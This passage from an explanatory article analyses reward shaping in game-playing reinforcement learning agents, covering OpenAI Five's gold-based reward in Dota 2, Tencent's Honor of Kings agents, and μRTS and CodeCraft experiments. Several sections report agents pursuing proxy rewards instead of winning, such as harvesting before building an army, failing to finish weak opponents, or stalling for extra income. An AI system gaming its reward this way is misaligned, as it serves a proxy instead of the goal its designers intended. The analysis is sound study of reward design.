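The offset $b$ also mattered for neural networks, where a designer can't set the starting estimates as easily. In Cart Pole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and gets a reward of 1 for every step it keeps the pole up. Shaping by the pole's angle helped when $b$ was 0 or negative, but the agents hardly learned when $b$ was positive. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to get out of a valley, and the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step. Of the values of $b$ tested, only 0 and 1 led to reliable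 solutions. The best results came with 1, which cancels the step penalty.

The Mountain Car potential was the car's speed, which is flawed in much the same way as a mineral count. The car loses potential each time it has to slow down to turn round, and a player loses potential when it has to spend minerals on an army. In the 20-step game, that purchase brings an immediate shaping reward of −0.5, and until the agent has won a few games, it has no evidence that anything good follows. The car's agents overcame this problem, but their games lasted at most 200 steps. In StarCraft II, thousands of steps can separate the first soldiers from the win, and an agent may stop buying soldiers long before it learns that they help it win.

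## Why did Dota 2 agents rewarded for gold still play to win?

OpenAI Five's agents played to win even though their reward appeared to favor collecting gold. They attacked early, won many games in well under the usual 45 minutes, and beat the world champions in April 2019. A hero got as much reward for gaining 1,667 gold as for winning the game, and it kept that reward after spending the gold, so the shaping theorem's guarantee did not apply. The agents probably still played to win because they were also rewarded for destroying parts of the enemy base, because scripts handled most of the spending, and because discounting reduced the value of a delayed win. OpenAI ran no experiment that separates these causes.

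### The weights

In the reward function OpenAI published in 2018, a hero got 0.006 for each unit of gold and 0.002 for each unit of experience, which raises a hero's level and makes it stronger. Spending gold or losing it by dying did not reduce the reward. Winning brought 10 in total: 5 for the damage done to the enemy's Ancient, 2.5 for destroying it and a bonus of 2.5.

The reward was 10 for winning and 0.006 for each unit of gold, so collecting about 1,667 gold gave as much reward as a win. A hero that collected 10,000 gold over a game got 60, six times the reward for winning.

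The weight for killing an enemy hero was −0.6 because a kill also brings gold and experience, which the hero is already rewarded for. The negative weight reduced the total reward for a kill but left it positive. For example, if a kill brings 300 gold and 400 experience, the hero gets 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 for them, and the −0.6 reduces this to 2.0.

The 2019 paper by Berner and colleagues lists slightly different weights:

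| Event | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Spending one unit of gold without using the courier | none | 0.0006 |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Landing the killing blow on a creep | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Dying | −1 | −1 |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | 6 |
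| Winning, including damage to the Ancient | 10 | 10 |

The courier is a unit that carries items from the shop to a hero. The new spending reward was a tenth of the reward for gaining the same gold, so it mattered little. The reward for killing creeps changed more. Berner and colleagues say the negative weight brought the total reward for a killing blow, including the gold and experience, down to about 0.4. With the 2018 weight, it would have been about 0.72.

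### What happened to a hero's reward before training used it

OpenAI adjusted these rewards in three ways. Let $\rho_i$ be the reward that hero $i$ gets from the table, $\bar\rho$ the average for its team and $\bar\rho_{\text{enemy}}$ the average for the other team. In the 2018 version, the hero's final reward $T$ minutes into the game was

$$r_i = 0.6^{\,T/10}\,\big[(1-\tau)\,\rho_i+\tau\,\bar\rho-\bar\rho_{\text{enemy}}\big].$$

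The number τ, which OpenAI called *team spirit*, sets how much of its reward a hero shares with its teammates. At 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at 1 all five get the team's average reward. OpenAI raised it from 0.2 to 0.97 during training.

Suppose one hero collects 1,000 gold at the 20-minute mark while its teammates collect none and the five enemies collect 500 each. The hero's own reward is 6, its team's average is 1.2 and the enemy average is 3. With τ = 0.2, the bracket equals 2.04, which the time factor of 0.36 reduces to 0.73. With τ = 0.97, the final reward is −0.60. The hero's reward is still higher than if it had collected nothing, but it is now negative because the team is falling behind.

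Team spirit doesn't change the team's total reward, so it can't make farming (steadily killing creeps for gold) less attractive to the team as a whole, but it does make farming alone less attractive to a single hero. At τ = 0.2, a hero whose teammates gather nothing needs 1,984 gold to match its reward for winning. At τ = 0.97, it needs 7,440, because its teammates get most of the reward for its gold, while all five heroes get the full reward for a win.

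OpenAI introduced reward sharing for a different reason. A hero learns basic skills more easily when its reward depends on its own actions, but it should eventually act for the team. Berner and colleagues tested this early in training. No sharing worked best at the very start, but sharing values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it.

OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the ten heroes' rewards add up to zero. OpenAI did this to keep the agents from finding "positive-sum situations", in which both teams gain. Otherwise, two teams could leave each other alone, farm for an hour and both collect a large reward. After the subtraction, if every hero gathers 10,000 gold, each gets a reward of 0 for that gold.

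Making the reward zero-sum gives agents a reason to interfere with each other, but they are still competing for gold and don't necessarily have a reason to finish the game. A team can gain reward by gathering more gold than its opponents or by stopping them from gathering it. If an enemy hero misses out on 1,000 gold, each hero on the other team gains 1.2 in reward.

The time factor multiplies a reward by 0.6 for every ten minutes played, so a win is worth 3.6 at 20 minutes and 1.3 at 40. Heroes become much stronger and collect more reward as a game goes on. OpenAI added the factor so that training wouldn't neglect the opening, and any effect on stalling was a by-product.

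The time factor gave agents a reason to hurry by reducing the reward for a late win, but it left gold gathered at the start at full weight. A win at 40 minutes counted only as much as 216 gold collected in the opening seconds. By the time of the 2019 paper, OpenAI had exempted the reward for winning or losing from the time factor.

### Too little farming at first

The agents did not prolong their games. OpenAI (2018) reports that at a public event in August 2018, the agents beat a team of audience volunteers within 14 minutes, then won two games against strong players in about 22 and 25 minutes.

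Berner and colleagues describe early agents that preferred large group fights to building up resources. If they got ahead, they won in under 20 minutes. If the enemy team avoided the early fights, the agents fell behind and often lost after more than 45 minutes. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one of the three lanes (the paths between the bases) and fought anyone who came. This brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the heroes missed the resources in the other two lanes.

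These agents were gathering too little gold rather than too much. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to lanes during training and penalising them for leaving, though a later comparison with and without the assignments found little benefit. With more training, the agents gave more of the gold to their strongest heroes. They attacked when well ahead and avoided fights to gather resources when behind.

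The reward may not explain the early aggression. In the August event each hero had its own invulnerable courier, while in the normal game a team shares one that can die. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the extra couriers led to the high-pressure style, because they kept bringing healing items and the heroes never had to break off an attack.

OpenAI switched to the single courier later that month. After six days of training with it, the agents lost to two professional teams at The International, the game's main tournament, in about 51 and 45 minutes. But Berner and colleagues list 12 wins over professional teams from October 2018 to April 2019. Ten of those wins took less than 40 minutes, though four of the ten ended early because the humans surrendered. So the extra couriers can't be the whole explanation, although some of the style may have carried over from the earlier training,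 since OpenAI kept training the same network.

### When would a winning team gain by waiting?

A team that is far ahead usually earns more gold than its opponents, so subtracting the enemy's reward does not remove its incentive to delay winning. Suppose its heroes earn 500 gold a minute each and the enemy's earn 300. The subtraction leaves 200 gold, which is worth a reward of 1.2 per hero per minute. With no time factor or discount, a little over eight minutes of waiting would be worth as much as the win, and the team could still win afterwards.

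The time factor and the discount both make the wait costly. If they together reduce the value of a win at a rate $k$ per minute, waiting has the higher return when

$$0.006\,g>10k, \qquad\text{or}\qquad g>1{,}667\,k,$$

where $g$ is the team's lead in gold per hero per minute. This assumes that the later win is certain and ignores experience and buildings. The time factor contributes 0.051 to $k$, and a discount with a half-life of $h$ minutes contributes $0.693/h$. OpenAI lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes during its training run in 2018, so the required leads were:

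| What makes waiting costly | Lead needed, in gold per hero per minute |
|---|---:|
| Time factor only | 85 |
| Time factor and a half-life of five minutes | 316 |
| Time factor and a half-life of 46 seconds | 1,592 |

With the time factor alone, a team with a lead of 200 would still benefit from waiting, but with either discount added, it would not. With the half-life of 46 seconds, waiting is worthwhile only if the lead is larger than what a hero normally earns in a minute, so an agent trained with that discount had almost no reason to postpone a certain win.

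The later agents discounted future rewards less. By the end of training, OpenAI had extended the horizon, the time after which a reward keeps about 37% of its weight, to 840 seconds. This reduced the penalty for waiting, but the reward for victory no longer shrank with game time, while the reward for gold did. If the time factor still applied to the damage to the Ancient, the lead needed to make stalling worthwhile was about 270 gold a minute at 20 minutes and about 560 at 40 minutes. A strong team might reach the first figure, particularly if experience counts too, so some stalling remains possible, but by these estimates it was a much worse choice than the raw comparison of 60 with 10 suggests.

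### Reward for taking the base apart

Discounting explains why agents would finish a game they could win at once, but not why they worked towards a win earlier in the game. With a half-life of five minutes and the 2018 time factor, a win 40 minutes away adds about 0.005 to the return at the start of the game, slightly less than the reward for one unit of gold, so the agents must have learned their opening play almost entirely from other rewards.

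Many of those rewards were for attacking. Destroying a first-tier tower earned each of the five heroes 2.25, the same as 375 gold, even if only one of them attacked it. Destroying one tower from each of the first three tiers and a barracks earned each hero 15.75, more than winning the game did. The 2017 StarCraft II agents that only mined had no such incentive to attack.

In June 2018, OpenAI instead took it as a sign of long-term planning that its agents were giving up gold from farming to gather and attack towers. But a tower has a large reward of its own, and the heroes collect most of it while the tower is losing health, so an agent that looked only a minute or two ahead could have made the same choice.

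A later experiment is better evidence that a long horizon helped. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several longer horizons. The win rate against the original agent rose with the horizon, up to the longest they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes. The agents could evidently learn from rewards several minutes away, even if the end of the game was beyond their horizon in the opening.

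### Gold that soon became items

OpenAI Five also had much less opportunity to hoard gold than a human player. A script chose which items each hero bought and in what order, and another script controlled the courier that delivered them. The agents therefore didn't have to learn that gold was useful or how to spend it. More gold led almost automatically to better items, which made it easier to kill enemies and destroy towers.

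This removes the main difficulty with rewarding StarCraft II agents for minerals, which is that they have to learn both what to buy and how to win with it. In Dota 2, the agents only had to learn to use a hero that was already growing stronger. The reward also counted only gains, so purchases never lowered it.

Opponents would normally punish a team that only farmed. The agents played 80% of their training games against their latest version and the rest against older ones. If one team farms while the other destroys its towers, each hero on the farming team loses 2.25 reward points for each first-tier tower and, under the 2018 rule, another 10 for a defeat. A win adds 10, so the difference between winning and losing is 20 points, equal to the reward for 3,333 gold.

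This pressure depends on the opponent attacking. Two passive teams would not punish each other, and an agent playing copies of itself could in principle stay passive for a long time. Subtracting the other team's reward makes this less stable, because neither team gains anything while both are passive, and the first to attack successfully gains an advantage. The early agents' preference for fighting suggests that they did not have to overcome passivity.

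### What OpenAI tested, and what it left in place

Berner and colleagues tested team spirit, lane assignments and the discount horizon separately, but they did not train an agent without the subtraction or the time factor. They also did not vary the gold reward by itself or compare scripted purchases with learned ones. They say that it was impractical to investigate every part of such an expensive system, and that they set many details without a full test. They built the reward once, from their own knowledge of Dota 2, and changed it only slightly because it worked fairly well.

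In 2018, OpenAI removed all the shaping rewards and trained an agent for the one-against-one version of Dota 2 using only wins and losses. It learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while, but reached the level of semi-professional players. On TrueSkill, a rating system based on game results, it scored 70, compared with 90 for the best agent trained with shaping.

The 2019 paper reports a similar, small-scale test in the full five-against-five game. An agent rewarded only for the result of the game reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. A hand-written program had about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had 254. On this scale, a gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of the time. The agent beat the hand-written program consistently, which surprised the researchers, though it needed far more games to learn than an agent with shaping.

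The researchers watched games played by the agent rewarded only for winning, and thought it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game. But the test also changed the horizon from 180 seconds to an hour, so the reward isn't the only difference between the two agents. Even with the same horizon, the test would show the value of all the extra rewards together, not of the gold reward in particular.

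The shaped reward did not always track winning. While investigating an unrelated fault, one of the researchers set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero. The changed agent won about 55% of its games against the original, but its shaped reward was roughly the same. Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had not found the improvement, since training adjusts the network only to raise the shaped reward.

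OpenAI also found a serious bug in the reward. The agents that beat amateur teams in 2018 had trained with a large penalty for reaching level 25, which takes a great deal of experience. They played well anyway, which is some evidence that agents can learn to play well despite a badly flawed reward. But a hero usually needs a long game to reach that level, so many short games would have ended before the penalty applied.

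The penalty may have discouraged the agents from prolonging games. OpenAI compared the old code with a version that fixed this bug and several others, including crashes during training, so the comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect. The agents still won quickly after the fix.

### Win-only training since then

Researchers have since compared rewards with and without shaping more carefully in Generals.io, a simpler strategy game. An earlier leading agent used potential-based shaping and won 71.9% of its games against a version without shaping, which had settled into an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* repeats the comparison with four training runs for each kind of reward.

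After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by an average of 150 Elo points, enough to win about 70% of games. After 48 hours, their lead had fallen to 90 points, or about 63% of games, and the best agent trained only on the result was rated higher than two of the four shaped agents. The paper's final, superhuman agent learned from about ten times as many frames, again without shaping. The researchers hypothesize that the advantage of shaping will shrink further with more training.

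The same may not hold in Dota 2, where games are much longer and involve ten heroes. Training ten times longer to avoid choosing a gold reward would also have been very expensive at OpenAI's scale in 2018.

### Honor of Kings

Tencent's agents for *Honor of Kings* also played strongly despite a large gold reward. The game is a mobile multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), the same genre as Dota 2. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that *Honor of Kings* has a smaller map and typically shorter games than Dota 2.

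The agents got a reward of 0.005 for each unit of gold, 0.001 for each unit of experience and 2.5 for destroying the enemy's home base. A win was worth only 500 gold, less than a third of the 1,667 in OpenAI's reward. Killing an enemy hero earned 1 on top of the gold, whereas OpenAI deducted 0.6.

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how Tencent trained them. Instead of one forecast of the total return, the network made five:

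- farming, including gold, experience and attacks on neutral monsters
- kills, deaths, assists and similar events
- damage and health
- attacks on towers and the enemy base
- winning

Training compared each of the five forecasts with the rewards in its own group and used their weighted sum as the overall forecast. When a team is about to win, the farming forecast should fall because the income is about to stop, while the forecast for winning should rise. A network with a single forecast has to learn the net effect of both changes. In a test with the full set of 40 heroes, separate forecasts produced a stronger agent than the method used for OpenAI Five.

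This helps the agent predict its rewards, but it does not make winning worth more gold. The discount also gave distant wins little weight. Tencent used γ = 0.998, the value OpenAI started its 2018 run with, so a reward lost half its weight every 346 steps. A win 3,460 steps away added about 0.0024 to the return, less than half as much as one unit of gold. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an earlier Tencent agent for one-against-one games whose discount also had a short half-life, about 46 seconds.

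The five-player agents won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams. In a public test against top-ranked players, they won 97.7% of 642,047 matches. A professional coach called their way of dividing resources "a bit weird but effective", and said his players gained slightly more gold and experience at some stages of the game after copying parts of it.

Gathering gold efficiently and winning evidently went together for these agents, as they had for OpenAI Five. Tencent's tests compared training schedules, forecasts, update rules and ways of choosing heroes, but did not include a version with a smaller gold reward or none, so they can't show whether the agents won because of that reward or in spite of it.

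## What have controlled comparisons in small strategy games found?

Agents rewarded for harvesting learned much faster than agents rewarded only for the final goal, but they delayed building an army and tended not to finish off a weak opponent. The clearest evidence comes from μRTS, a strategy game so small that one researcher can train dozens of agents that differ only in their rewards. Doing the same was too expensive for OpenAI with *Dota 2* and for Tencent with *Honor of Kings*. But the main μRTS comparison used an opponent that acts at random, and later projects usually changed the opponents, maps or network along with the reward.

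### A strategy game on a small grid

In μRTS, two players compete on a grid, often 16 by 16 cells, and each usually starts with a base and at least one worker. Workers gather resources and put up buildings. A base produces more workers, and a barracks produces combat units, which are light (cheap and fast), heavy (expensive and slow) or ranged. The game counts time in ticks.

A StarCraft II worker keeps mining after a single order. *Gym-μRTS* explains that its agents must instead order every step of every trip, such as "move north one cell" or "harvest the resource to the north". An agent that leaves its workers alone therefore earns nothing, so it can't fall back on passive mining as the 2017 StarCraft II agents did. The map also holds a limited amount of resources, which caps the reward for harvesting.

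### Letting a second agent have the shaped reward

Huang and Ontañón compared sparse and shaped rewards on three tasks:

| Task | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| LearnToAttack | 1 for each valid attack order | The same, plus the distance by which the agent's nearest unit gets closer to the enemy base |
| ProduceCombatUnits | 1 for each combat unit | 7 for each combat unit; 1 for each building, each harvest and each load returned |
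| DefeatRandomEnemy | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | 5 for a win; 7 for each combat unit; 1 for each harvest, load returned, worker and valid attack order; 0.2 for each building; 0.2 times the distance gained towards the enemy base |

In the third task, the agent earns more points for a single combat unit than for a win. Three loads of resources, worth 6 points in total, also earn more than a win. The opponent picks actions at random, but is five times as likely to pick an attack, a harvest or a return as any other action.

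*Action guidance* trains two agents at once. The main agent learns only from the sparse reward, and a helper learns from the shaped reward. At each step, the helper acts with probability ε, and otherwise the main agent acts. This probability stays at 0.95 for a while and then falls steadily, so the main agent gradually takes over.

Both agents learn from the same games, whichever of them was acting. When the main agent learns from one of the helper's actions $a$ in state $s$, the algorithm weights that action by

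$$\frac{\pi_{\text{main}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{helper}}(a\mid s)}.$$

If the helper chose the action with probability 0.5 and the main agent would have chosen it with probability 0.1, the action counts a fifth as much. The algorithm also limits how much this ratio can affect a single update.

The helper soon learns to harvest and build soldiers, and sometimes wins. The main agent can therefore learn from the helper's wins long before it could win on its own. Because the main agent gets no reward for harvesting, it has no incentive to harvest more than it needs to win.

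Huang and Ontañón tried three schedules. In the long one, ε stays at 0.95 for 2 million steps and falls to 0 over the next 7 million. In the short one, it stays at 0.95 for 800,000 steps and falls to 0 over the next 1 million. In the mixed one, ε stays high for 2 million steps and falls to 0.5 over the next 2 million, so the helper still chooses half of the actions at the end.

They also ran each schedule with an extra rule that skips the update whenever a batch of play contains no reward. They suspected that updating on too many such batches made the main agent settle on a bad policy too early.

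They trained every version ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the mean and spread of the scores, always measured by the task's sparse reward:

| Training | LearnToAttack | ProduceCombatUnits | DefeatRandomEnemy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse reward | 3.30 ± 5.04 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Sparse reward, with skipping | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 ± 0.00 | 9.57 ± 0.30 | 0.08 ± 0.17 |
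| Guidance, long | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 8.31 ± 2.62 | 0.11 ± 0.35 |
| Guidance, long, with skipping | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 6.96 ± 4.04 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
| Guidance, mixed | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.67 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.37 |
| Guidance, mixed, with skipping | 10.67 ± 0.12 | 9.36 ± 0.35 | 0.30 ± 0.42 |
| Guidance, short | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 2.95 ± 4.48 | −0.06 ± 0.04 |
| Guidance, short, with skipping | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.48 ± 0.51 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |

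Agents trained on the sparse reward alone learned very little. In LearnToAttack they scored 3.30 ± 5.04, which is consistent with three runs scoring 11 and seven scoring 0, so most runs probably never learned to attack. In ProduceCombatUnits, which requires harvesting, building a barracks and then training soldiers, they produced almost nothing, while agents trained on the shaped reward averaged 9.57 combat units.

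### Soldiers only after the last harvest

In ProduceCombatUnits, the agents with the shaped reward didn't start making combat units until they had harvested everything on the map. In Huang and Ontañón's example of this, the agent had three combat units at tick 1,410. Another agent, trained with the short schedule and skipping, harvested and built at the same time and had three at tick 890.

The average scores do not show this difference, because the task counts units regardless of when they appear. The two kinds of agent averaged almost the same number of units, 9.57 and 9.48. In a real match, an early attack could destroy a player that has spent the first 1,400 ticks harvesting.

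The shaped reward may not have favored harvesting first. A combat unit earned 7 and a harvest only 1, and discounting makes an early 7 worth more than a late one. An agent that was good at maximising this reward would presumably have started producing soldiers as soon as it had the resources. Huang and Ontañón think the agents harvested first because the harvesting rewards were easy to find, and looked for other rewards only when those ran out. If so, the agents mostly failed to optimise their reward, and the bonus hurt their performance by giving them something easier to learn.

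Guided agents on the long schedule with skipping also waited until the resources had gone. The main agent never received the harvesting reward, but it learned this order of play from millions of steps of the helper's games. Huang and Ontañón conclude that longer guidance helps the agent find the sparse reward more reliably but biases it more towards the helper's behaviour.

The short schedule left the main agent more room to find a better strategy, but its score dropped visibly between 1 and 2 million steps as it abandoned what it had learned from the helper, and then recovered. Without the skipping rule, many runs on this schedule never recovered, which is why the schedule's average without the rule is only 2.95.

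### Failing to beat a player that acts at random

Of the three tasks, only DefeatRandomEnemy involves winning a match. An agent that won every game would score 1. The mean score was −0.07 with the sparse reward, 0.08 with the shaped reward and 0.52 with the best guided variant.

A result near 0 can mean either draws or equal numbers of wins and losses. The example game for the shaped reward suggests draws. In that game, the agent built workers, a barracks and combat units and attacked enemy units, but still hadn't won at tick 6,000. The guided agent in the matching example was about to win at tick 440.

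The shaped agent had little reason to win quickly. It earned 1 for every valid attack order, so it could keep collecting reward while an enemy was alive, and the 5 it earned for winning was less than it could get for producing one more soldier. Different runs also learned very different styles, with some attacking at once with their workers and others concentrating on harvesting and production. Huang and Ontañón attribute this to the styles earning similar amounts of shaped reward. The best guided agents nearly always attacked at once with workers, which is an efficient way to beat this kind of opponent.

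With ten runs each, the difference between 0.08 and 0.52 is unlikely to be due to chance. But 0.52 is the score of the best of six guided variants, chosen after the results were known, and its spread of 0.35 means that some runs did much worse. The same schedule without the skipping rule scored 0.11, about the same as the shaped reward. Both short schedules scored slightly below 0, no better than training on the sparse reward. One of them had learned the better habits in ProduceCombatUnits, so a designer couldn't have chosen a schedule on one task and relied on it for the other.

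Skipping didn't help consistently either. With the long schedule, it improved the result against the random opponent but lowered the number of combat units in the other task. Huang and Ontañón call their results on skipping inconclusive.

Their version of the game was also easier than the one competition programs play, because an agent could order only one unit per tick. The random opponent had the same restriction. They left stronger opponents to future work.

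### More income and the same number of wins

*Gym-μRTS*, from 2021, moved on to real opponents and let the agent give orders to all its units at once. It trained every agent with a shaped reward, never on the game's result alone, so it can't show what the harvesting reward contributed. It does unintentionally compare agents that gathered different amounts under the same reward.

The researchers tried two ways of giving units orders. In the first, the network chose one unit's action, received a simulation of the game after that action, and then chose the next unit's action. In the second, called Gridnet, it produced orders for every cell of the map at once. The Gridnet agents earned far more shaped reward. They built more barracks, produced more combat units, and harvested with three workers, which the researchers had not seen any existing μRTS program do. Yet their win-or-loss results were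 about the same as the other agents'.

The researchers suspect that the two methods learned differently because one credits the reward to a single unit's action and the other credits it to all the orders together. Gridnet looked much better when judged by shaped reward alone, but a stronger economy and a bigger army did not bring more wins.

The best agent won 91% of its games against 13 programs, most of them from past μRTS competitions. It used the unit-by-unit method and trained for about 60 hours on a single machine. It usually harvested with two workers, attacked early with others and moved on to soldiers later, so the harvesting reward didn't stop it from fighting. Its training opponents were probably a major reason. It trained on 24 games in parallel, 18 of them against CoacAI, the winner of the 2020 competition, which would have beaten an agent that only harvested.

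The agent also had a weakness unrelated to hoarding, which appeared against its most difficult opponent, the program Droplet. Droplet usually destroyed the agent's first barracks. The agent then kept trying to build another until it ran out of resources, and lost to Droplet, which had more left.

### From a shaped reward to the result

An agent trained with reinforcement learning first won the annual μRTS competition in 2023. It was RAISocketAI, and its training moved from a shaped reward to the result of the game, as Goodfriend (2024), in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*, describes. The network made a separate forecast for each of three rewards:

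- a shaped reward like that of *Gym-μRTS*, but with more for combat units that take longer to build
- the result, as a win or a loss
- the difference between the two players' units, valued by what they cost

As with Tencent's *Honor of Kings* agents, the algorithm compared each forecast with its own reward and added up the results, called *advantages*. Here, though, the weights changed during training:

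$$A = w_{\text{shaped}}A_{\text{shaped}} + w_{\text{result}}A_{\text{result}} + w_{\text{units}}A_{\text{units}}$$

The shaped reward had most of the weight at first, and the game's result had most of it by the end, with the weights changing linearly between phases. Each forecast also had its own discount factor, so a designer could count a distant win without counting equally distant harvests. Separate forecasts also stay valid when the weights change, whereas a forecast of one combined reward becomes wrong with every change.

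After this first stage, the agent won 91% of its games against the programs used to test the *Gym-μRTS* agent, but only 20% against CoacAI. Goodfriend then trained it for three more rounds. Half of its training games were against CoacAI in the first round, and against CoacAI or Mayari, the 2021 winner, in the other two. From the second round on, the reward depended mainly on the result of the game. After this training, the agent won 98% of its games overall and about 90% against each of the two champions.

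It isn't possible to tell how much the change to the result reward contributed to this improvement, because no version kept the shaped reward to the end with everything else the same. The agent was also practising against the opponents it had been losing to, and in the last round Goodfriend also changed the network and the rules that block pointless actions.

Goodfriend used the shaped reward again when training specialised copies of the agent for three new maps. Two were larger than any in the first training, and one had a wall of resources between the players. Training used the result reward alone at first, then a mixture of the result and shaped rewards, and finally the result reward alone. Each copy won more than 90% of its games on its own map. The original agent had won less than 10% on the map with distant resources. An agent that wins on one map may rarely win on another, and the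 shaped reward then gives it something to learn from.

Goodfriend notes a similar sequence in the agent that won the first season of Lux AI, a programming contest with a related game. The agent's designer used shaped rewards on a small map, then switched to rewards based on wins and losses on larger ones.

Goodfriend later tried to remove the shaped reward and its schedule. Repeating the earlier approach, with training on small maps first, gave win rates of 60% on the map with distant resources and under 20% on the largest one. He then trained a network to imitate recorded games between existing programs and to predict who would win them. Because the network could already play and predict the winner, he could continue training it on wins and losses alone. DeepMind's AlphaStar had learned its economy from human games in much the same way, but μRTS has no human players, so Goodfriend used games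 between scripted programs instead.

### When shaping helped in a game without resources

Kliem and Dasgupta report results that favor shaping. In their capture-the-flag game, a defender has to tag an attacker who is trying to carry off the flag. They rewarded the defender for getting close to the attacker and penalized it for getting close to the edge of the field.

Both rewards generally made the defender learn faster. Its final score stayed about the same against an attacker that followed a fixed path, but fell by about 20% against one that dodged, until the researchers made the shaping rewards change twice as steeply with distance. When the researchers trained the defender against both attackers in random order, it settled on a good policy with shaping, but still had not done so after 800,000 steps without shaping.

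The researchers give the formula for potential-based shaping, but the two rewards they list depend on the current distance, not on how it has changed, so the theorem doesn't cover those rewards as written. Against the dodging attacker, a defender trained with both rewards chased the attacker off the field and so scored worse than a defender trained with either one alone. Doubling the weight of the boundary reward could fix this.

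A reward for saving energy did more harm. The defender learned to wait almost motionless near its flag and tag the attacker on its way out, and its score fell by 50 to 60%. The game had no minerals or soldiers, so the result is only weak evidence about hoarding, but it shows that designers need to adjust even sensible shaping rewards to the opponent and to each other.

### The same reward, two agents

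In October 2026, *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* compared two μRTS agents that received the same reward for playing the game, including for harvesting. One learned only to play, while the other also learned to carry out commands such as "produce more workers" or "build heavy units", which a second program chose during the game. The researchers trained each agent once, with the same amount of play and against the same opponents.

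These were their win rates, leaving out draws, against the three opponents where the difference was clear:

| Opponent | Without commands | With commands |
|---|---:|---:|
| RAISocketAI | 1% | 34% |
| The *Gym-μRTS* agent | 61% | 93% |
| ObiBotKenobi, a scripted program | 55% | 97% |

Two agents with the same harvesting reward can differ greatly in strength, so when agents from separate projects are compared, an improvement may come from something other than the reward. RAISocketAI, for instance, finished its training mainly on wins and losses and still beat both agents in most games. But it had also trained for 70 days' worth of processor time and practised against past champions, so its success cannot be credited to the reward alone.

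One test in the paper points to a limit of such rewards. The agent gets the same shaped reward, 0.5, for ordering a light, heavy or ranged combat unit. But from the same mid-game position against CoacAI, it won all eight games when commanded to build light units and lost all eight when commanded to build heavy ones. The agent has to learn this difference from the result of the game.

The command reward includes a small resource reward that is much harder to exploit than the one for harvesting. It applies when the agent has a command to build certain combat units but no barracks yet. Progress towards a barracks is

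$$\phi = \begin{cases} 0.3\,\min(R/5,\,1) & \text{while saving} \\ 0.6 & \text{while a worker is constructing} \\ 1 & \text{once a barracks stands} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the stock of resources. The agent gets three times any increase in φ beyond the highest value it has reached under that command. Saving the first five resources therefore earns 0.9 in total, and the sixth earns nothing. If the agent spends the five on something else and saves them up again, it gets nothing for the second five. Starting construction earns another 0.9 and finishing it 1.2, so the agent can't collect most of the reward by saving alone. The researchers did not test this term separately.

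### Rewarding a share of the army in CodeCraft

*Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by the software engineer Winter, describes agents that learned to play CodeCraft, a small game modeled on StarCraft, within hours on one graphics card. The agents earned no reward for unspent resources. Each player controls a fleet of drones, built from modules that let them harvest, build, shoot, shield themselves or move faster. A new drone costs 5 resources per module. Each player starts with one large drone, the mothership, and wins by destroying every enemy drone.

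Let $S$ be the total cost of a player's drones, adjusted for damage. The main part of the reward is the change at each step in

$$P = \frac{2\,S_{\text{self}}}{S_{\text{self}}+S_{\text{enemy}}} - 1.$$

$P$ is 0 when the two fleets are worth the same, 1 when the enemy has nothing left and −1 when the agent has nothing left. The changes in $P$ add up to 1 over a game the agent wins and −1 over a game it loses. Minerals don't count toward $P$ until the agent turns them into a drone.

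A mothership has ten modules, which would cost 50 resources. If each player also has one undamaged drone worth 20, building a second raises the agent's $P$ from 0 to 0.125, while destroying the enemy's drone raises it to 0.167. The gap grows as the agent pulls ahead. When the agent has 150 resources' worth of drones and the enemy has only a mothership, another drone adds 0.045, while destroying the mothership adds 0.5.

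An income bonus keeps rising as long as the agent gathers. By contrast, $P$ can't reach 1 while the enemy still has a drone, however much the agent produces, so a larger economy can't fully substitute for winning. But a player with nine tenths of all the drone value has a $P$ of 0.8, which is close enough that it might reasonably decline a risky final attack.

The agents were almost always aggressive. They usually harvested just enough to build a fast drone with two missile modules, sent it to find the enemy, and kept fighting from then on. They won 90 to 98% of their games against a scripted program that began by building harvesters, and about 70% against another that scouted early and attacked the mothership with stronger drones.

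Winter found it somewhat disappointing that the agents hardly ever invested in their economy. He suggests that the training may have kept them from discovering slower strategies, or that such strategies don't work in CodeCraft. The reward doesn't obviously discourage slower strategies, since a harvesting drone adds as much to $S$ as a fighting drone of the same cost. But training began on tiny maps, where even randomly moving drones kept running into each other, and the agents switched to armed drones within the first million samples. They may have learned to fight before they had any use for a larger economy.

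Goodfriend had less success with a similar idea in μRTS. His third reward, the difference in value between the two armies, didn't help to train the main agent, so he mostly left it out when he trained networks for larger maps. But that agent already had a detailed shaped reward, which included a reward for every combat unit, so a second measure of the army may have added little.

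## What happens in games where gathering is most of the play?

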